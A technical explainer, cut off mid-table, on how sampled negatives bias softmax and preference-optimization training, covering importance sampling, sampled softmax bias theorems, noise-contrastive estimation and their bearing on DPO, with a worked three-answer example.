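# Bias from sampled negatives in preference optimization, and the corrections recommender systems developed

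## Background: replacing a sum over all answers with a few sampled ones

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The training loss pushes up the probability of one response in each pair, called the positive, and pushes down the probability of the other, called the negative. In preference data, the two are usually labeled "chosen" and "rejected". Developers use these methods late in training, once a model can already write fluent text, to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or safer.

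A prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, but training uses only one or a few of them as negatives. Where those negatives come from can change what the model learns. Researchers met this problem years earlier in word models, where the negatives are words, and in recommender systems, where they are videos, songs or products. Much of the theory of when sampled negatives bias training, and how to correct the bias, comes from that work.

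### The softmax and its gradient

Take a model that has to pick one answer y from a fixed list, given an input x. It gives every candidate a score s(x, y), which can be any real number. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of them all:

p(y | x) = exp(s(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(s(x, y′)) over every candidate y′

The sum Z(x), called the partition function, is different for each input, such as a sentence, user or prompt. In a word model, the candidates are the possible next words. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) is an overview of how recommenders learn from clicks, views and purchases. It uses the same formula for the probability that a user picks a given item from a catalogue.

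The standard way to train such a model is maximum likelihood: adjust the parameters so that the answers in the data become as probable as possible. For an observed answer y⁺ the loss is −log p(y⁺ | x), which equals −s(x, y⁺) + log Z(x). Its gradient has two parts:

∇loss = −∇s(x, y⁺) + Σ p(y | x) ∇s(x, y)

The sum comes from differentiating log Z, which weights each candidate's ∇s by exp(s)/Z, the model's probability for that candidate. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the observed answer's score and lowers every candidate's score in proportion to its current probability. The observed answer is also one of the candidates, so the net upward weight on its score is one minus its probability. *Adaptive Sampled Softmax with Kernel Based Sampling* (Blanc and Rendle, 2017) states this as one formula, in which the derivative with respect to any score is the model's probability minus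 the label, where the label is 1 for the observed answer and 0 for the rest.

Suppose the model gives the observed word a probability of 0.7 and its closest rival 0.2. The observed word's score gets a push of +0.3, the rival's gets −0.2, and all the other words share the remaining −0.1. Averaged over a large dataset, the pushes cancel only when the model's probability for each answer equals that answer's frequency in the data. This is why the full loss has the right optimum and why the downward pushes matter as much as the upward ones. The tutorial *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) traces the same two-part gradient, which raises the score of the data and lowers the score of whatever the model would produce, through a wide range of generative models.

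### Why the sum needs sampling

The downward part involves every candidate on the list. *Quick Training of Probabilistic Neural Nets by Importance Sampling* (Bengio and Senecal, 2003) describes an early neural language model in which this took one pass through the network per vocabulary word, for every training example. Later designs needed only an inner product per word, but vocabularies had grown too. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) used a vocabulary of 793,471 words and reports that the full computation was prohibitively slow during training, even on graphics processors.

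Language modellers mostly avoided this problem by splitting words into subword pieces, which made vocabularies small enough for the exact softmax. Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting the LogQ Correction* that recommenders can't do the same, because their catalogues often run to millions of items and songs can't be split into shared pieces as words can. Their production model for a music streaming service trains on 16,384 sampled negatives at a time, and they test it on an index of more than 2 million items.

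The sum is far larger for whole responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. A language model can still compute the probability of any one response exactly, because it multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens, and each of those comes from a softmax over a vocabulary small enough to sum over. But once something such as a reward reweights whole responses, computing exact probabilities requires the intractable sum over all of them.

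The downward part of the gradient is an average over the model's own distribution, so the obvious way to estimate it is to draw a few samples. But drawing from a softmax over a flat list of items requires the partition function, which takes as much computation as the original sum. Engineers instead draw from a distribution Q that is easier to sample from, which may be uniform over the catalogue or proportional to popularity. A very common choice is in-batch negatives, where the positives of other examples in the same training batch serve as negatives. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already processed them. Language models can sample from their own distribution over responses one token at a time, with no computation beyond the generation itself. Alignment methods therefore have options that recommenders lack, including negatives generated by the model itself.

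### Variance, gradient bias and the wrong optimum

Three different things can go wrong when a few samples replace the full sum, and people often call all of them "bias."

Variance is how much the sampled gradient changes from one draw to the next. For example, one batch of negatives may include a strong rival to the positive while the next does not. If the gradient is correct on average, this noise cancels out over many suitably small steps. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, relies on this. High variance slows training and can make it unstable, but it does not change the solution that training approaches.

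Gradient bias is the difference between the average sampled gradient and the gradient of the full loss. It is hard to avoid here because, as Rendle notes, the sample is inside a logarithm. Even if an estimate of Z is correct on average, its logarithm is too low on average, because overestimating Z raises the logarithm by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. The same happens with sums over responses. When the partition function is estimated from N responses from a frozen model, *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the downward bias of the estimate's logarithm at order 1/N. For the usual form of sampled softmax, Blanc and Rendle proved that the gradient is unbiased only if the negatives are drawn from the model's own softmax, which sampling was meant to avoid computing.

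More training steps do not remove this gap. Under the analysis in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020), training with a suitable step size reaches a solution when there is no persistent bias, but a persistent bias limits it to a neighbourhood of the solution. Using more negatives per step usually helps because it reduces the bias.

The wrong optimum is a fault of the objective, and it can occur with perfectly accurate gradients. Call an objective consistent if its optimum, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, is the target distribution P that the developers want the model to match. An inconsistent objective leads somewhere else, and careful optimization only gets the model there more precisely. Nor do extra negatives necessarily help. Popular items turn up more often among in-batch negatives, so a loss that ignores this pushes them down too hard, as Khrylchenko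 and colleagues describe, and a larger sample from the same source repeats the same imbalance. (The usual remedy in recommenders is the logQ correction, which subtracts the log of an item's sampling probability from its score during training.)

Gradient bias and a wrong optimum are separate faults, because a gradient is biased only relative to a particular loss. A biased gradient of one loss can be the exact gradient of another, which may have the right optimum.

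Jozefowicz and colleagues explained sampled training with a guessing game. The model sees one answer drawn from the data and K negatives drawn from Q, in random order, and guesses which one came from the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given candidate is the real one is proportional to P(y)/Q(y), so for the same P(y), an answer that Q produces more often is less likely to be real. The model gives each candidate a probability proportional to exp(s(x, y))/Q(y), and its loss is the negative log of the probability it gave the real answer. The expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the Bayes probabilities. They match for every possible set of candidates only if exp(s) is proportional to P, in which case an ordinary softmax over the scores recovers P. This argument does not depend on K. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling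 for Conditional Models*, proved that this ranking objective is consistent for any K of at least 1, provided that Q gives every answer some probability and the model can represent P.

Dai and Du show that the gradient of the ranking loss has the same form as the maximum-likelihood gradient, with the full downward sum replaced by an estimate from the K + 1 candidates. The estimate uses importance weighting, which weights each sample in proportion to its target probability divided by its sampling probability. The result is an unbiased gradient of the ranking loss but a biased estimate of the likelihood gradient, and Ma and Collins note that the bias of importance sampling disappears only as K goes to infinity. If the model is flexible enough to represent the target, the two losses share an optimum, and the discrepancy between their gradients vanishes there. Otherwise, the two losses may lead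 to different approximations of the target.

Similar losses can have different optima, so a small change to the formula can remove the guarantee. Rendle writes that sampled softmax with a fixed number of negatives converges to a different solution from the full softmax, no matter how long training runs. This does not contradict Ma and Collins, because they analyze a different loss. Rendle's version divides the exponentiated scores of the negatives by their sampling probabilities and leaves the positive's unchanged, while Ma and Collins divide the positive's as well. Because of this one term in the denominator, Ma and Collins's objective reaches the target with a single negative, while Rendle's needs ever more of them.

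### Rewards, reference models and the optimum they imply

In alignment the target usually comes from a reward instead of directly from data. Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions reasonably well. A frozen copy of it, π_ref, serves as the reference model against which later training measures change. A reward r(x, y) expresses how good response y is for prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the established approach, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses and then train the language model π to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the objective in its common form:

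maximize the average of r(x, y) over responses from π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence in the penalty is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model no longer scores accurately, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

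This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y′ | x) · exp(r(x, y′)/β)

This follows from moving the reward inside the logarithm of the penalty, which turns the objective into −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x). Only the first term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. The optimum therefore reweights the reference model's probabilities toward higher reward. If β = 0.1 and one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the reference model's odds of the first over the second are multiplied by e², about 7.4. With a large β, the probabilities change only slightly.

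The solution is itself a softmax, over all possible responses, with log π_ref + r/β as the score. That brings back the partition function in its most intractable form. Even with the reward in hand, Rafailov and colleagues observe, estimating Z(x) is expensive. They rearrange the formula to isolate the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses. The remaining term, β · log(π_θ/π_ref), is the implicit reward of a trained model π_θ. A model that has become more likely than the reference to give a response is behaving as if that response had a high reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model so that differences in implicit reward predict which response people preferred.

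This removes the partition function from the calculation, but the choice of negatives still matters. In older work, Rendle shows that sampled softmax with a single negative becomes a logistic loss on the difference between two scores, shifted by the log of the negative's sampling probability. DPO's loss has the same logistic form, with implicit rewards as the scores, but no shift. Whether it needs one depends on how the preference pairs were produced.

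### Judged and constructed pairs

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model generates two responses to each prompt, and people then choose the one they prefer. In such a judged pair, the sampling distribution determines which responses are compared, and the comparison determines which one becomes the positive. A response that the model generates often will appear in many pairs, but it can be either the positive or the negative.

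A constructed pair takes its chosen response from one source and its rejected response from another, without comparing the two. In a programming example from Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, the chosen response is a working solution from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the rejected one is a failed attempt by a separate frozen model. Tests confirm that each chosen program works and each rejected one fails, but no judge compares them. A response is pushed down as often as the rejected source writes it and the filter lets it through, so the sampling distribution becomes part of what the model learns. Constructed pairs look the same in a data file as pairs labelled by comparison, since both consist of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and DPO accepts either.

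Cai and colleagues' experiments show how much the source of rejected responses can matter. For a student model with 14 billion parameters, they held the prompts, the chosen responses and the training procedure fixed, and varied only the share of rejected responses that came from a much smaller Llama model with 1 billion. The rest came from the student's original version, before it had learned from GPT-4o's solutions. As the small model's share rose from zero to 100%, the student's average success rate on new programming problems rose from 59.73% to 63.28%. For most student sizes, using gibberish as the rejected responses improved little on further training with the chosen responses alone. That fits Dai and Du's advice that noise which is too easy to tell from data teaches a model little. The advantage of the small model's failures over those of a model the student's own size fits that advice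 less well, because it suggests that negatives can also be too close to the data. These scores were measured after one pass over 24,248 prompts, so they show that the source of the negatives affects the outcome of a finite training run, but they don't show what model the loss would produce with unlimited data.

### Three answers and one test

We can settle that second question exactly with an example small enough to write out. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C.

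| Answer | Target P | Sampling distribution Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 |

P is the distribution that the trained model should match. Depending on the method, it represents the frequencies of words in text, the choices of users, the answers that people write, or the optimum π* for some reward. Q supplies the negatives and, unless stated otherwise, is also the reference model. The two columns differ on purpose. Q produces A and B more often than P does, and it produces C only one time in ten, although P gives C almost a third of the probability. A sum of three terms doesn't need sampling, but a case this small makes it possible to compute the final distribution of any objective and compare it with P, number by number.

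The same test applies to a word model, a video recommender or a method for aligning a chatbot. We first find out where the negatives come from. We then work out which distribution optimizes the objective, assuming unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution over the answers, and check whether it is the intended one. These assumptions are deliberately unrealistic. They rule out limited data and an inflexible model as explanations, so any remaining mismatch must come from the objective.

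## Bengio and Sénécal's language model: estimating the softmax gradient from sampled words

In *Adaptive Importance Sampling to Accelerate Training of a Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Senécal and Bengio (2003) trained an early neural language model that needed a separate pass for every candidate word. They used the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of American English, with a vocabulary of 14,847. Exact training took 113 days to reach its best test score on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, which was slow enough to make sampling nearly necessary.

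Bengio and Sénécal computed the upward part of the gradient exactly because it involves only the observed word. They estimated the downward part using a few words drawn from an n-gram model, which predicts words from counts in the training text. A unigram model uses only each word's overall frequency, while a bigram model also uses the preceding word. Bengio and Sénécal presented the approach at a conference in January 2003, and a journal version of the later work followed in 2008.

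### From importance weights to a self-normalized estimate

The downward part is the average of ∇s over the model's own probabilities p. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) turns it into an average over Q (leaving out the input x to keep the formulas short):

Σ p(y) ∇s(y) = Σ Q(y) · [p(y)/Q(y)] · ∇s(y)

We can draw m words y₁, …, yₘ from Q, multiply each word's gradient by p(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ), and take the average. A word that Q produces three times as often as p does counts a third as much each time it is drawn. This importance-weighted estimate is correct on average even with m = 1, as long as Q gives every word some probability. But p(yᵢ) equals exp(s(yᵢ))/Z, so computing the weights requires Z, the sum that sampling was meant to avoid.

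Senécal and Bengio got around this by estimating Z from the same draws. Let w(y) = exp(s(y))/Q(y), which requires only the score of the sampled word. The average of w over Q is Σ Q(y) · exp(s(y))/Q(y), which is exactly Z. Putting the sample's average weight in place of Z gives the self-normalized estimate:

Σ p(y) ∇s(y) ≈ Σᵢ w(yᵢ) ∇s(yᵢ) / Σⱼ w(yⱼ)

The fractions w(yᵢ)/Σⱼ w(yⱼ) add up to one, so they act as a small softmax over the sampled words.

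### Why the ratio is biased

The numerator and the denominator are each correct on average, up to the same factor of m, but their ratio is not. This is clearest with a single draw, where the weight cancels, so the sampled word gets a fraction of exactly one and the correction for Q has no effect.

In the three-answer example, suppose the model already matches the target, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, B and C. The exact downward push on C's score is 0.3, which balances the upward push from the 30% of the data in which C is the observed answer. Q produces C only 10% of the time. The proper importance weight of 3 would make up for that, but self-normalization caps the push at 1, so the average push on C is only 0.1 with a single draw, though the cap matters less with more draws.

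If the steps are small and each answer has its own score, we can find where training ends up by looking for the probabilities at which the average updates cancel.

| Draws per step | Average downward push on C when the model matches P (exact value 0.3) | Probability of C after training (target 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | tends to 1 |
| 2 | 0.153 | tends to 1 |
| 10 | 0.257 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.295 | 0.305 |

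With three draws or fewer, training never settles. C appears in only 27% of samples of three, so even if every appearance pushed its score down by the largest possible amount, the average push would be less than the 0.3 needed to balance the data. C's score keeps rising, and the model's probability for C tends to one. With four or more draws, there is a balance point, but it gives C too much probability. With a fixed number of draws from a fixed Q, the method therefore converges to something other than the target, and it approaches the target only as the number of draws grows.

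The same ratio appears in recent work on fine-tuning language models. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion to show that the leading error depends on how strongly the weighted sum and the total weight vary together, and that it shrinks in proportion to 1/m. It also describes a standard correction called the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each draw left out in turn, then takes m times the full estimate minus m − 1 times the average of the recomputed ones. This cancels the error of order 1/m and leaves one of order 1/m². For two draws in our example, the jackknife raises the average push on C from 0.153 to 0.206 (twice the two-draw value, minus the one-draw value), still well short of 0.3. The bias had no visible effect on the training curves in that paper's experiments, so its size depends on the setting.

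### Drifting weights and the adaptive sampler

Uneven weights also increase the variance. Senécal and Bengio tracked this with the effective sample size, (Σ w)²/Σ w², which approximates how many draws from the model's own distribution would give an estimate with the same variance. It equals the number of draws, m, when all the weights are the same and falls towards one when a single draw dominates. They drew words in blocks until the effective sample size passed a target, and computed the full gradient instead if the sample grew too large.

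With the P and Q of our example, 100 draws from Q are about as useful as 69 from the model. If the model learns to give C a probability of 0.9 in this context while Q stays the same, the effective sample size of 100 draws falls to about 12. The problem is far worse with a real vocabulary. If a unigram sampler produces some word once in 10,000 draws and the network gives that word a probability of one half in a given context, an effective sample size of 50 takes about 125,000 draws. This is more than eight times the vocabulary size in the Brown experiments.

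Small samples from the unigram model were adequate in Senécal and Bengio's first passes through the data. As the network improved, small samples made the training error rise, and the number of draws needed grew exponentially. Switching to a fixed bigram or trigram sampler made the problem worse. One likely reason is that these models give tiny probabilities to word sequences missing from the training text, while the network generalizes to them from similar words.

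The effective sample size can also be misleading, because it depends only on the words that were drawn. Ten draws from our Q miss C 35% of the time. When they do, the remaining weights are so even that the effective sample size is above 9.8 out of 10, even though the estimate has left out the answer that matters most.

Bengio and Sénécal's solution was to train the sampler along with the network. After each step, they used the scores the network had already computed for the sampled words to update the n-gram model. They moved its probabilities for those words part of the way towards the network's proportions, keeping the words' combined probability unchanged. A second update adjusted how much the sampler relied on bigram counts rather than unigram counts, depending on how common the preceding word was.

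With an adaptive bigram sampler and a target of 50, the network needed 9 passes through the data and 26 hours to match the test score that exact training had reached after 18 passes and 113 days. That is about 100 times faster, compared with 19 times in the earlier conference paper. The number of draws now grew roughly in line with training time.

The sampled network had a slightly better test perplexity than the exactly trained one, 196.6 against 204, and a simple trigram model scored 253.8. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better, and a value of 200 corresponds to choosing among 200 equally likely words.) Perhaps the sampling noise reduced overfitting on a training set of only 800,000 words, but a single comparison on one small corpus can't establish that. The size of the speed-up also depends heavily on the architecture. Sampling saves less computation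 in later designs, where scoring a candidate takes only an inner product.

### The only unbiased sampler

Later versions of sampled softmax always put the observed answer in the denominator, with its exact score, and sample only the negatives. The estimated probability of the observed answer y⁺ is then

p′(y⁺) = exp(s(y⁺)) / [exp(s(y⁺)) + (1/m) Σᵢ exp(s(yᵢ))/Q(yᵢ)]

where Q is now a distribution over the negatives alone. This prevents the runaway behaviour of the single draw, because the observed answer always has a competitor and always competes. The bias remains, however, and the proof by Blanc and Rendle that only one choice of Q removes it is short.

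The denominator equals Z on average. But 1/x is convex, so an underestimate of Z raises 1/Z by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. This makes p′(y⁺) too high on average, so the upward push on the observed answer, which is 1 − p′(y⁺), is too weak on average. The bias disappears only if the denominator is the same for every sample. That requires exp(s(y))/Q(y) to be the same for every negative, so Q must be proportional to exp(s(y)), which is the model's own softmax over the negatives, and then even one draw gives Z exactly.

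We can check this with A as the observed answer and a model that matches P. With A left out, Q draws B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25. Drawing B gives an estimate of 0.652 for A's probability, and drawing C gives 0.294. On average, the estimate is 0.563, but the correct value is 0.5. If we instead draw B and C in the model's proportions of two to three, both outcomes give exactly 0.5.

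Blanc and Rendle then looked for a distribution that stays close to the softmax but is quick to sample from. In their models, an item's score s is the inner product of a context vector and an item vector, and they draw each item with probability proportional to 100 · s² + 1. The square of an inner product equals the inner product of two longer vectors, one computed from the context and the other from the item. To add up the squared scores for a group of items, they therefore only need to store the sum of the items' long vectors and take one inner product with the context's long vector.

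The sampler arranges the items in a binary tree with a stored total at every branch. It starts at the root and repeatedly picks a branch with probability proportional to its total, until it reaches a single item. A draw from 100,000 videos takes about 17 choices. The drawback is that the long vectors have roughly d² entries if the original ones have d. Because squaring makes very negative scores large and positive, just like very positive ones, Blanc and Rendle also changed the model's softmax to use the absolute values of the scores.

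They compared samplers on the Penn Treebank, a text collection with about a million training words and a vocabulary of 10,000, and on two YouTube datasets with 10,000 and 100,000 videos. The YouTube models predicted the next video from a user's features and the last three videos watched, with 113 million and 187 million training examples. They trained every model until it stopped improving and measured its loss under the full softmax, so a gap in the final losses indicates bias rather than slow training.

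When the negatives came from the exact softmax, the final loss was the same for every sample size, as the theorem predicts. With uniform sampling, the loss depended heavily on the number of samples, and further training did not make up for using too few. The quadratic sampler came close to the exact one with tens to hundreds of samples, and it needed 10 to 100 times fewer samples than uniform sampling to reach the same quality.

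Extra samples barely sped up training. On the Penn Treebank, Blanc and Rendle saw no difference in speed between 160 quadratic samples and larger numbers. They attribute this to the random choice of training examples, which adds more noise than the random choice of negatives, so reducing the noise from negatives hardly matters. In these experiments, then, more negatives helped mainly by lowering bias.

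### How close does the sampler have to be?

The theorem rules out every distribution but one, but it doesn't tell an engineer how much harm a near miss does. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sampled Softmax with Random Fourier Features*, derived upper and lower bounds on the gradient bias for any Q. The leading term of the upper bound is proportional to

[Σ exp(2s(y))/Q(y) − (Σ exp(s(y)))²] / (m · Z³)

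with both sums running over the negatives. The expression in brackets is the variance of the estimate of the negatives' sum from a single draw. It is zero when Q matches the softmax. The division by Q(y) means that one high-scoring answer that Q almost never produces can dominate everything else, so a good sampler has to get the ratio exp(s)/Q roughly constant for all the negatives. Matching the popular answers well is not enough.

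By this standard, a quadratic function approximates an exponential poorly. Rawat and colleagues scaled all the vectors to length one, which makes the exponential of a score depend only on the distance between two vectors. Random Fourier features, which are cosines and sines with random frequencies, can approximate such functions closely, and they work with the same tree.

With 500,000 classes, computing the loss took 32.3 milliseconds with exact softmax sampling, 8.2 with the quadratic sampler and 1.7 with 200 random features. With 10,000 classes, the quadratic sampler was slower than exact sampling, taking 6.5 milliseconds instead of 1.4. On Delicious-200K, a classification dataset with about 205,000 classes, the top prediction was correct 42% of the time with exact sampling, 41% with random features, 40% with the quadratic sampler and 36% with uniform sampling.

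Those rankings did not hold up well elsewhere. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Sampled Softmax with Inverted Multi-Index*, compared samplers with only 20 negatives per example and introduced one based on clustering. In its better version, they group the item vectors around 32 centres, subtract the nearest centre from each vector, and group the remainders around another 32. Every item then belongs to one of 1,024 cells. The sampler picks a cell according to how well its centres match the context and how many items it holds, then picks an item from the cell uniformly. The cost of choosing a cell does not grow with the catalogue. These are the test perplexities for a recurrent network on two text collections:

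| Source of negatives | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full softmax, no sampling | 109.2 | 123.3 |
| Multi-index | 117.8 | 132.3 |
| Word frequency | 139.8 | 171.7 |
| Quadratic kernel | 143.2 | 162.4 |
| Random Fourier features | 145.6 | 232.1 |
| Uniform | 160.0 | 211.5 |

Random Fourier features did worse than uniform sampling on WikiText-2, probably partly because Chen and colleagues used 32 features, whereas Rawat and colleagues had used 1,024 for their main comparison on the Penn Treebank. Chen and colleagues also found the method extremely sensitive to its temperature setting. More surprisingly, sampling by word frequency, which ignores both the context and the model, beat both kernel samplers on the Penn Treebank, so a sampler based on the model helps only if it approximates the model's distribution closely enough.

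Chen and colleagues bound the gradient bias by a constant times √((D − 1)/(m + 1)), where D is the average of p/Q over the model's own distribution. For P and Q in our example, D is 1.45, and dividing 100 draws by 1.45 gives the earlier effective sample size of 69. So the same mismatch increases both the variance and the bound on the bias. The bound falls more slowly with m than the 1/m rate in Rawat and colleagues' analysis, so it is looser for large samples.

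*Size- and Dispersion-Corrected Two-Level Softmax Sampling* shows that samplers which first choose a cluster and then an item within it can give clusters the wrong probabilities by ignoring how many items a cluster contains and how widely the similarities inside it vary. The multi-index sampler accounts for the number of items but not for the variation within a cell, because it draws the final item uniformly. Using finer cells reduces that variation.

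### No formula can remove the bias

All these samplers improve Q and keep the sampled softmax formula. Lin, Liu and Lin (2025), in *Sampled Estimators For Softmax Must Be Biased*, proved that changing the formula instead can't remove the bias if Q is fixed before the model computes its scores. When k negatives are sampled from such a Q, and k is smaller than the total number of negatives n, no function of their scores and the observed answer's score has an average equal to the softmax probability for every possible set of scores. The gradient of the softmax loss with respect to a score consists of such probabilities, so an unbiased estimate of the gradient is impossible too.

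The smallest case has two negatives and one draw. Let a and b be the exponentials of the two negatives' scores after subtracting the observed answer's score. The softmax probability of the observed answer is 1/(1 + a + b). Suppose we pick one negative with equal chances and apply some function h to its value. For the result to be correct on average, h must satisfy

h(a) + h(b) = 2/(1 + a + b)

for all positive a and b. Setting a = b leaves only one candidate, h(a) = 1/(1 + 2a). Now try a = 1 and b = 2. The left side is 1/3 + 1/5 = 0.533, and the right side is 2/4 = 0.5. The only candidate fails, so there is no unbiased h.

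Unequal sampling probabilities and item-specific corrections, which are what importance weighting uses, don't help. Let the first negative come up with probability q, and allow a different function for each:

q · h₁(a) + (1 − q) · h₂(b) = 1/(1 + a + b)

The left side is a function of a plus a function of b, so its values at (1, 1) and (2, 2) must have the same total as its values at (1, 2) and (2, 1). On the right side, the first pair gives 1/3 + 1/5 = 0.533 and the second gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. The totals differ, so the softmax's dependence on the two scores cannot be written as a sum of functions of one score each.

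For larger samples, Lin and colleagues consider lists in which the negatives take only two values, b₁ and b₂. When all the negatives equal b₂, every sample is the same, so the estimate must be 1/(1 + n·b₂). They then replace some of the negatives with b₁ and show by induction that the estimate for a sample made up entirely of b₂ must also equal a combination of terms that all vanish as b₁ grows. This is a contradiction, because 1/(1 + n·b₂) is positive and doesn't depend on b₁. The argument requires k to be smaller than n, so that at least one negative is always outside the sample and its score could be anything. The result extends from uniform sampling to any sampler fixed in advance, because averaging over all relabellings of the negatives turns such a sampler into a uniform one.

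Some recent papers still claim to remove the bias. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) states in an appendix that subtracting log Q from the sampled scores makes the gradient unbiased, which contradicts both theorems unless Q is the softmax. In *Batch Size or Negatives?*, Sabitov, Volkov and Zaytsev (2026) present a correction that they call unbiased. It uses the average exponentiated score of all the negatives, which takes as much computation as the full sum, so they estimate it from the sampled negatives. That estimate makes the correction another function of the sample, so the theorem applies to it. On four recommendation datasets, they found no statistically significant difference between training with the correction and without it.

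### Ways around the theorem

The impossibility result applies to estimating one gradient, so it doesn't rule out a different objective with the same optimum, such as Ma and Collins's ranking objective. Lin and colleagues also cite work that rewrites the training problem to remove the logarithm of the softmax while keeping the same solution for certain types of model. They think their negative result makes such reformulations more worthwhile.

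The theorem also doesn't apply to a scheme that occasionally computes the whole sum, because its sample is not always smaller than the full list. For example, one could compute the exact gradient with probability 1/100 at each step, multiply it by 100, and otherwise skip the step. The estimate would be correct on average, but its variance would be very large.

The remaining option is to let the sampler depend on the current scores. Kernel samplers do this, so Lin and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover them, but Blanc and Rendle's does. Sampled softmax with a quadratic sampler is still biased because the sampling distribution differs from the softmax. Drawing from the softmax is unbiased but takes too much computation for a flat list of items. Language models draw from their own distribution whenever they generate a response, so they can estimate an average over it without importance weights.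 The weights are needed again when the responses come from another model, and over a long response each weight is a product of hundreds of per-token ratios.

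## word2vec and noise-contrastive estimation: when sampled negatives still lead to the right optimum

Researchers had found a different loss with the right optimum long before Lin and colleagues proved their theorem. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed learning a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. They applied the method to natural images, using models whose partition functions were impractical to compute. The classifier's positives are real data, and its negatives are noise drawn from Q.

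### Telling data from noise

Suppose we draw K negatives from Q for each observed answer, then pick one of these K + 1 answers without knowing its source. An answer y comes from the data at a rate of P(y) and from the negatives at a rate of K · Q(y), so the odds that y came from the data are P(y)/(K · Q(y)). A classifier that gets these odds right for every answer has in effect learned P, because we know K and Q and can multiply the odds by K · Q(y) to recover P(y).

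The method builds the classifier out of the model itself. In the version that Ma and Collins analyze, the estimated probability that y is real for input x is

g(x, y) = σ(s(x, y) − log Q(y) − log K − γ)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability, and γ is a single number that training adjusts along with the model's other parameters. The difference s(x, y) − log Q(y) is the corrected score. The binary objective is the classifier's loss on one positive and K negatives:

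loss = −log g(x, y⁺) − Σᵢ log(1 − g(x, yᵢ))

For a single input with unlimited data, the average loss is lowest when the classifier gives the correct odds for every answer. K and Q then cancel, leaving exp(s − γ) = P.

In the three-answer example with K = 1, A makes up half of the positives and 60% of the negatives, so the probability that a given A is a positive is 0.5/1.1, or 0.455. For B and C, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.75. As odds, the three are 0.833, 0.667 and 3. Multiplying each answer's odds by its Q gives the target probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

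At the optimum, γ equals log Z, so training finds the partition function without computing the sum, and the learned probabilities add up to one even though nothing in the loss requires it. Maximum likelihood can't treat Z as a free parameter, because the likelihood would rise without limit as γ fell. In noise-contrastive estimation, lowering γ also makes the classifier mistake negatives for data, which the second part of the loss penalizes. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, proved that a fully flexible model has no other optimum, as long as Q gives some probability to every answer that occurs in the data.

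### Picking the real answer from a set

The ranking objective is the loss in the guessing game from the background section, where the model sees the positive among K negatives and has to pick it out:

loss = −log [ (exp(s(x, y⁺))/Q(y⁺)) / Σ exp(s(x, y))/Q(y) ]

The sum runs over all K + 1 candidates. This is an ordinary softmax over the corrected scores, and many later papers call it InfoNCE. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so γ isn't needed. The drawback, as Dai and Du point out, is that training no longer yields Z, so anyone who needs normalized probabilities must estimate it separately.

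Ma and Collins prove that this objective is consistent for any K, using the fact that the average loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones for every set of candidates. If some parameter setting represents P, its predictions match for every set, so it is an optimum. Any other optimum must also match for every set, because each set has a nonzero probability of being sampled.

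If the model's guesses about which answer is the positive are correct, its softmax probabilities are also correct. In a set with one copy of an answer y and K copies of another answer y′, the model's probability that y is the positive is 1/(1 + K · exp(d)), where d is the corrected score of y′ minus that of y. The correct guess therefore determines d and, since Q is known, the difference between the two uncorrected scores. Repeating this for every pair of answers determines all the scores up to a shared constant, which does not affect the softmax.

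Suppose the model in our example is given A and C. The probability that A is the positive and C the negative is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The correct prediction therefore gives C a 0.78 probability of being the positive, even though A is the more common answer in the data. The odds that A rather than C is the positive are 0.05/0.18, or 0.278. Multiplying these odds by Q(A)/Q(C), which is 6, gives 1.67, the ratio of A to C in the data (0.5/0.3).

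The calculation requires negatives drawn from Q. Occasionally a negative is the same answer as the positive, and the proof relies on keeping such negatives.

### How this fits with the biased gradient

We can see the gradient bias of the ranking loss, relative to the full softmax, by starting from a model that gives A, B and C a third each and computing the average push on each score:

| Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
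|---|---|---|---|
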